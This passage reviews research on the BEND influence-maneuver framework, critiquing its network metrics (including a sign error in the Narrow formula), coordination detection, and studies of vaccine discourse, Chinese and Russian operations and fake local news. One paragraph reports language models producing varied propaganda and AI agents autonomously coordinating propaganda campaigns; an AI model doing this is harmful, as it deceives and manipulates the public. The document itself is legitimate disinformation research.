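A site with 80 links to its own group and 20 to other groups has a Back score of 80/101, or 0.79, and a Bridge score of 20/101, or 0.20. The two scores add up to almost 1 for any site with many outgoing links, so a high Back score guarantees a low Bridge score. If the site receives 200 links, 150 of them from sources that also link to another member of the group, its Boost score is 150/201, or 0.75. If the weighted average rating of its sources is 40, its Negate score is 0.60.

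Back and Bridge count outgoing links, while Boost and Negate count incoming ones. A site with a high Back score therefore supports its group but may not receive any support itself.

The printed formula for Narrow has a sign error. Narrow is meant to be high when most of a site's links come from a few sources. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the links are spread, which Carragher and colleagues intended to divide by its maximum and subtract from 1. But the printed formula leaves out the minus sign in the definition of entropy, so it adds the entropy instead:

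- Printed: Narrow = 1 − (Σ p log p) / log n
- Corrected: Narrow = 1 + (Σ p log p) / log n

Here p is each source's share of the links and n is the number of sources. If four sources each supply a quarter of the links, the corrected score is 0, but the printed formula gives 2. If one source supplies 97 percent and the other three supply 1 percent each, the corrected score is 0.88 and the printed one is 1.12. The printed version runs from 1 to 2 and rises as links become more diverse, which is the reverse of what the paper describes.

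Carragher and colleagues tried their metrics on 20 sites belonging to European think tanks, conservative American think tanks, and Kremlin-aligned "pseudo think tanks" aimed at Western audiences. For comparison, they ran the sites' headlines and links through NetMapper and ORA. The old software gave every site a Back score of zero, although many linked to others in their group. It gave its two highest Bridge scores to Global Research and SouthFront, two pseudo think tanks with no links to any think tank outside their group. The new formula gives both a Bridge score of zero. This is a clear improvement, though the old software was built for social media posts and the only text it had here was headlines.

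The pseudo think tanks had the highest average Boost score, but the underlying difference was small. About 3,400 websites linked to at least two of them, compared with 3,300 for the European group and 2,800 for the American one. The groups differed more in the quality of their links. Sites linking to the pseudo think tanks had an average authority rating of 31, against 43 for the American group and 46 for the European one. Across all the sites, those with higher Boost scores tended to receive fewer links from government and university websites.

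The pseudo think tanks also had the highest Negate scores because of low-quality links. The formula can't distinguish bad links that a rival uses to damage a site's standing from cheap links that an operator buys to promote its own site, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone was attacking the site.

The same ambiguity appears in the second case, the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin news sites. Carragher and colleagues analyzed the 99 sites that had a link to or from another site in the network. The group containing the Crimea and Vologda news sites had the highest Boost score (0.81) and the highest Negate score (0.83). That pattern fits a set of minor sites supporting a few larger ones.

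Carragher and colleagues used the Louvain method to group the Pravda sites because the sites had no predefined groups. The algorithm looks for clusters with many internal links. They point out that this tends to produce low Bridge scores, and every group averaged below 0.22. The focus on internal links also tends to produce high Back scores, which partly explains the averages of 0.98, 0.78 and 0.75 in the top three groups.

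The study concludes that the metrics have "face validity", meaning that the results look right for cases that experts already understand. Both cases involved sites that researchers had already linked to the Kremlin. Local newspapers with the same owner might also link to each other and score highly on Back. The study does not show how often the metrics would make ordinary groups like these look suspicious.

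### From labels to coordinated influence

A BEND label describes an act, and unconnected people often perform the same act. If thirty residents leave a council meeting and each posts that old people will be lonely without the library, an analyst can correctly label all thirty posts as dismay. To call them coordinated influence, the analyst also needs evidence that the accounts acted together toward a shared aim.

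Evidence of coordination comes from comparing accounts with each other. Ng looks for four kinds: social (mentioning the same accounts), semantic (using the same hashtags), referral (sharing the same links) and textual (posting similar text). Each is stronger evidence when the posts are close together in time. If thirty accounts post the same sentence and link within two minutes, that is much harder to explain by chance than if they do so over a month. The analyst should also rule out ordinary causes, such as a petition site that supplies a ready-made message or a widely shared news story.

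Burghardt and colleagues linked two accounts if both had posted the same hashtags in the same order, in posts with at least three hashtags, and treated each connected cluster of accounts as a campaign. In the French election data, this method flagged about 29,000 accounts, 94 percent of them in one cluster. A cluster that large needs closer inspection because one account may match a second, and the second a third, even though the first and third share no hashtag sequence.

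Matching exact text is also becoming less reliable. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 X accounts that used language models to produce slightly different versions of the same political messages, and a search for identical wording would miss many of these versions. According to the USC Information Sciences Institute's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), platforms can still look for accounts that quickly reinforce one another or push nearly identical narratives with no obvious connection. These signs can be visible even when each post looks natural.

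Shared links can be evidence that websites have a common goal, but only if the analyst has not already assumed that they do. Carragher and colleagues treat all the sites in a group as having the same goal, which they call a strong assumption. It is reasonable for known Kremlin proxies, but for an unfamiliar group the analyst would need separate evidence, such as common ownership or a set of sites that exist only to link to the others.

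Accounts can be coordinated, and their maneuvers correctly identified, without having anything to do with the topic under study. Burghardt and colleagues also searched posts collected around Balikatan, a US-Philippine military exercise, in 2023. The largest coordinated cluster was promoting *Pathaan*, a Bollywood film, and GPT-3.5 correctly found the excite maneuver in posts urging people to book tickets. The cluster later moved on to another film with little apparent overlap in directors or producers. The researchers suspect that the accounts belonged to a promotion service for hire.

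## What studies using BEND found and how far to trust them

Most published applications of BEND come from Carley's own group, including one of the most detailed, the vaccine study by Blane and colleagues. It compares how supporters and opponents of COVID-19 vaccination tried to persuade people on Twitter as the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine became available.

### The vaccine study

The study covers about 0.9 million tweets from December 1–7, 2020, the week before the first doses; about 1.5 million from December 8–10; and about 1.4 million from January 25–31, 2021. The maneuver labels come from the 100 most widely spread tweets on each side in each period. The labels follow the older definitions, so "neutralize" here means attacking a leader.

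Vaccine supporters relied mainly on excite and explain. They celebrated the 90-year-old British woman who received the first dose, and health organizations described how the vaccine worked. Opponents relied on dismay and distort, warning of infertility and death and claiming that the vaccine could alter a person's DNA. Both sides tried to build and boost their own community while narrowing and neglecting the other. Supporters backed health officials, government leaders and vaccine makers, and opponents tried to neutralize largely the same people.

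The overlap between the two sides is more informative than the contrast, some of which is unsurprising because people who want a vaccine will tend to welcome its arrival. Supporters also used dismay, to warn of what could happen to people who refused the vaccine, and opponents also used explain, citing published lists of side effects alongside pseudoscience. When three former US presidents volunteered to be vaccinated, supporters used the news to enhance their case, while opponents tried to distract from it by bringing up the presidents' past relations with China. Supporters also added hashtags such as #antivaxxers to their own messages, a tactic known as hashtag hijacking.

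The labels cover 600 of about 3.8 million tweets. Blane and colleagues chose the tweets that had spread the furthest, so the sample is better evidence of what people saw than of what a typical user posted. The paper reports no measure of agreement between human coders, so readers can't tell how many labels another analyst would have assigned differently.

### Did Twitter "nuke" the anti-vaccine community?

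In mid-December 2020, Twitter introduced a policy against misleading claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Blane and colleagues conclude that the policy "nuked" the anti-vaccine community by sharply reducing its users and tweets. In the table below, the first three rows and the last row come from their figures, and the other two are calculated from those figures.

| | Dec. 1–7 | Dec. 8–10 | Jan. 25–31 |
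|---|---|---|---|
| Users labeled anti-vaccine | 36,609 | 47,566 | 19,519 |
| Anti-vaccine tweets | 31,200 | 55,406 | 30,560 |
| Pro-vaccine tweets | 186,726 | 292,607 | 338,035 |
| Anti-vaccine tweets per day | 4,457 | 18,469 | 4,366 |
| Anti-vaccine share of tweets from either side | 14% | 16% | 8% |
| Average confidence in anti-vaccine labels | 84% | 85% | 67% |

Between the first and last periods, the number of anti-vaccine users fell by 47 percent, but their tweets fell by only 2 percent. The drop in tweets looks large only in comparison with the middle period, when the first vaccinations were major news and both sides tweeted more. The anti-vaccine share of tweets fell by almost half because vaccine supporters tweeted far more in late January than in early December.

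The dates of the middle period are also uncertain. The paper's abstract describes three one-week periods, but its methods section lists only December 8–10 for the second. Hicks, who reused the data, gives December 8–10 in one place and roughly December 7–14 in another. If the period lasted a week, opponents posted about 7,900 tweets a day, not 18,500. That would lower the peak but not affect the comparison between the first and last periods, which both lasted seven days.

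The fall in users is harder to dismiss, but it has problems too. The first period has more anti-vaccine users than anti-vaccine tweets, so the user count must include accounts with no tweets in the tweet total. The stance detector also classified vaccine opponents with much lower confidence in January. If some opponents had stopped using telltale hashtags to avoid removal, the software could have missed them even though they were still posting.

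The study doesn't separate the policy's effect from the effects of other events. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter suspended more than 70,000 accounts for promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory, and some of their owners probably opposed vaccination too. Blane and colleagues found that the number of bots among the top 100 anti-vaccine super-spreaders fell from about 16 to 4. Their explanation fits this drop, but the QAnon suspensions could explain it equally well. A stronger study would check how many of the December accounts Twitter had suspended for vaccine claims, follow daily counts around the start of the policy, and compare Twitter with a platform that had no such policy.

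Even if the policy caused the whole decline in users, "neglect", which covers shrinking a group, would be a better label than "nuke". The community had not been dismantled, since it was still tweeting as much as it did in early December.

### Operations and suspected operations

BEND labels are easier to interpret when other evidence already shows the accounts belong to an operation. In *Mapping state-sponsored information operations with multi-view modularity clustering*, Uyheng, Cruickshank and Carley (2022) started with more than 23,000 accounts that Twitter had publicly linked to the Chinese state. They split the data at a jump in posting in November 2019, then used an algorithm to group accounts with similar interactions, wording and hashtags. It found seven groups before the jump and twelve after.

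The algorithm found the groups, but the researchers decided which maneuvers each one represented. They applied the label "dismay" to posts portraying Hong Kong protesters as a violent mob, and "build" and "enhance" to posts rallying people around the police. They labeled accounts posing as fans of Korean pop music "boost" and "distract". In the second period, they also found groups using "boost" and "enhance" to promote national solidarity during the pandemic. They conclude that the groups played different parts in one effort to protect China's reputation.

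The finding that the groups promoted different messages is well supported, because each had its own characteristic hashtags. Their influence is less well supported. The accounts averaged only 2.8 followers in the first period and 2.1 in the second, so a label such as "build" or "boost" is much more likely to describe what they were trying to do than what they achieved.

Danaditya (2021), in *Using Network Analysis on Twitter Data to Identify Threats*, first had to establish that an operation existed. The study examined Indonesian protests against a presidential decree that opened the alcohol industry to investment. It found 3,591 hashtags, most of which looked like random four-character strings, such as #5cn2, and 94 percent of them appeared only once. The accounts using them posted slight variations of the same messages. Many of the messages were sympathetic to an Islamic state, and some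 mentioned a cleric with a large following. This is good evidence of coordination that does not depend on BEND.

Danaditya then applied four labels: build for the accounts' mentions of one another, back for their mentions of the cleric, bridge for their attempt to reach his audience, and boost for their promotion of an Islamic state. The sequence closely resembles Carley's account of the Firibi gnome bots. Boost is a poor fit because it refers to enlarging a group, not promoting an idea. For bridge, Danaditya doesn't report how many of the cleric's followers later interacted with the accounts. The clearest measured effect is that bots in the group pushed one protest hashtag onto Indonesia's trending list.

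Danaditya was at Carnegie Mellon and adapted the study from a project for Carley's course, so it is not a good example of outside use of BEND. The language-model test by Burghardt and colleagues is a better one, although it produced no accuracy figures for BEND.

### The war in Ukraine

Several studies compare the two sides of the war in Ukraine. In a 2024 article in *Social Network Analysis and Mining*, Marigliano, Ng and Carley examined tweets from the 2022 invasion, the middle of that year's fighting and Ukraine's Kherson counteroffensive. They combined BEND with moral foundations theory, which sorts moral appeals into types such as care and loyalty. They found that pro-Russian bots presented the invasion as necessary and protective and disparaged Ukraine and NATO. Pro-Ukrainian accounts countered these messages and appealed for global solidarity.

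Kloo, Marigliano and Carley (2024), in *Multiplatform Social Cybersecurity Analysis of the Information Environment*, compared Twitter with Telegram. Their Twitter data cover five weeks around the invasion but include only bots and the accounts they interacted with. Pro-Ukrainian bots favored positive network maneuvers, while pro-Russian bots favored negative maneuvers and interacted more with neutral users.

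Kloo and colleagues' Telegram data cover a single day, March 1, 2022. Neglect was by far the most common maneuver, which they explain by noting that users on both sides regularly posted insults belittling the other. But insults can also bring a group closer together, so the count is evidence of hostility but not that communities were shrinking.

Kloo and colleagues also report that about 30 pro-Russian users, apparently real people, were the only ones to use two of the maneuvers, which they take as a sign of a deliberate strategy. They name the two as neutralize and back in their results section, but as build and neutralize in their discussion. They also call neutralize and back narrative maneuvers in the results, although both act on networks. Because the finding concerns only about 30 of more than 66,000 users, and the account of what they did is inconsistent, it is a lead for further investigation.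 Kloo and colleagues do describe the report as a demonstration of ORA, not a comprehensive analysis of the war.

In *Dynamics of Russian anti-war discourse on X (Twitter)* (2026), Alieva and Carley study the communities, bots and framing in Russian-language posts about the war. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study by the software vendor OwnYourAI, the pro-government community mainly used back, dismiss, distract and engage, while the opposition used build, dismay, enhance and negate. If the summary is right, each side combined two positive maneuvers with two negative ones, unlike the bots in Kloo and colleagues' Twitter data.

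### Real and fake local news

"Pink slime" sites look like local newspapers but have no local reporters, and much of their content is automated or partisan. *Comparison of Online Maneuvers by Authentic and Inauthentic Local News Organizations* (Lepird and Carley, 2023) compared Facebook posts linking to these sites with posts linking to real local papers. Of about 336,000 posts collected, the study kept only those about elections, 465 for pink slime and 385 for real news. The software labeled only the headlines.

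Posts sharing pink slime (articles from fake newspapers) used the "explain" and "excite" maneuvers more often, while posts sharing real news used "negate" more often. BEND classes the first two as positive and "negate" as negative, so an analyst who took "positive" to mean trustworthy would have favored the fake newspapers. Lepird and Carley suggest that automated articles rely on statistics and quotations from databases, which make a headline look explanatory.

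The software labeled more than half the posts in both groups as distract. One example was a real newspaper's morning digest, which covered several subjects, as digests normally do: Biden's campaign launch, a lawsuit against Trump and an abortion ban in North Dakota. Another was a headline about Rhode Island investigating possible double voting, which was on topic because the dataset was about elections. The high count for distract probably results more from applying the software to headlines without a specific topic than from anything either kind of publisher did.

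The paper's other results also need care. It names neutralize both as a maneuver that pink slime posts used more and as one that real news posts used more, but its examples and conclusion show that the one for real news should be negate. It also gives January 12, 2023, as the last date for the real news posts, although Biden did not launch his campaign until that April.

The network labels are even less reliable because Facebook's data did not show which pages interacted with one another. Lepird and Carley instead connected two pages if both had linked to the same news site. They acknowledge that the owners of two such pages may not know of each other.

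### Simulated countermeasures

Researchers can't easily experiment on a real online community, so Carley's group has also tested maneuvers in simulations. In 2021 it built a model of Twitter in which simulated users exchanged messages and changed their beliefs, then used BEND maneuvers to counter a simulated disinformation campaign. The model included three network maneuvers (back, build and neutralize) and four narrative ones (excite, dismay, explain and dismiss). Build worked best of the network maneuvers. Changing the emotional and logical content of tweets also influenced what the simulated users believed.

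An earlier simulation by Beskow and Carley modeled the attacker's side. According to START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, the simulation supported the idea that bots can increase belief in disinformation by backing influential accounts and bridging communities. Both results depend on the rules the modelers wrote for how users respond. The 2021 result is a good reason to test community-building against real disinformation, but it doesn't show that a health agency would do better by building a group than by explaining a vaccine.

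### Closed metrics and independent checks

Published critics have mostly objected to BEND's scope or structure. The Atlantic Council called it incomplete, and Pastor-Galindo and colleagues preferred DISARM's finer divisions. A more serious problem is that hardly anyone has independently checked the labels in the studies.

The closed software makes such checks difficult. Carragher and colleagues wrote that they could not compare their formulas with the originals because the originals were proprietary, even though Carley co-wrote the paper. Outsiders can still run ORA-PRO on the same posts, or label posts by hand using the published definitions. But rerunning the program shows only whether its output is repeatable, not whether it is correct.

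Carley, who co-wrote most of the BEND studies, also has a commercial interest in the method because her company sells BEND software. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and she has also published unfavorable results, including the failed attempt to predict network changes from BEND labels and the webgraph study's finding that the old software gave misleading scores. Still, buyers have good reason to want a test by someone with no stake in the product.

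Some of the planned checks would not have been independent. Hicks proposed using ORA-PRO to look for the intended maneuvers in computer-generated posts, and MOMUS, another Netanomics product, to check whether the posts were realistic. Blane and colleagues say their vaccine results inform the thresholds for improving ORA-PRO. If Netanomics used those results to tune the software, the tweets behind them would not be a fair test of it.

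There also appear to be no published figures for how often human coders agree on BEND labels. Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a similar scheme, in which people labeled social media posts with 14 propaganda techniques. Agreement was low, so they grouped the techniques into three broader categories. This suggests that BEND coders might have similar trouble, since BEND has even more labels and they overlap.

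A better check could follow the example of *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026), a study of hostile content in seven influence operations. Three human experts and nineteen language models labeled the same 102 items, which deliberately included many borderline cases. The study then reported each model's agreement with each expert and with the majority of experts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. A similar test of BEND could have two people label a few hundred posts without seeing the software's answers, then report kappa separately for each maneuver, because good agreement on excite could hide poor agreement on enhance in a combined figure.

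According to the same study, differences between campaigns may come from their language, period or available targets, as well as their operators' intentions. This also applies to BEND comparisons. For example, Lepird and Carley studied pink slime posts spanning more than three years and several elections, so some of the differences they found may reflect what was in the news.

### Effects and intentions

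*Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025), a comparison of frameworks, says BEND helps users evaluate a campaign's impact and scale. The applied studies support the claim about scale better than the claim about impact. They can show how many posts contained signs of a maneuver, but they seldom measure what happened to the target. The vaccine study did measure a change in a community, but its difficulties show that a before-and-after count isn't enough to establish a cause.

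Another objection is that the same BEND labels apply to health officials and propagandists. Carley included positive maneuvers deliberately, which makes sense if the purpose is to describe persuasion. But in the vaccine study, "explain" covers both trial results and pseudoscience, so a tool that flagged suspicious accounts by their maneuvers would risk flagging doctors too.

A 2026 study of Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for staged videos and fake news sites, instead measured effects on Google searches. Searches are useful evidence because they come from the audience, whereas a BEND label usually describes the sender's message. Searches don't show belief, since people also look up stories they doubt, and researchers still have to rule out other news that could have caused a rise in searches. An analyst could combine the two methods by first labeling the maneuvers in a set of false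 stories, then testing whether stories that use dismay, for example, lead to more searches than stories that use distort.
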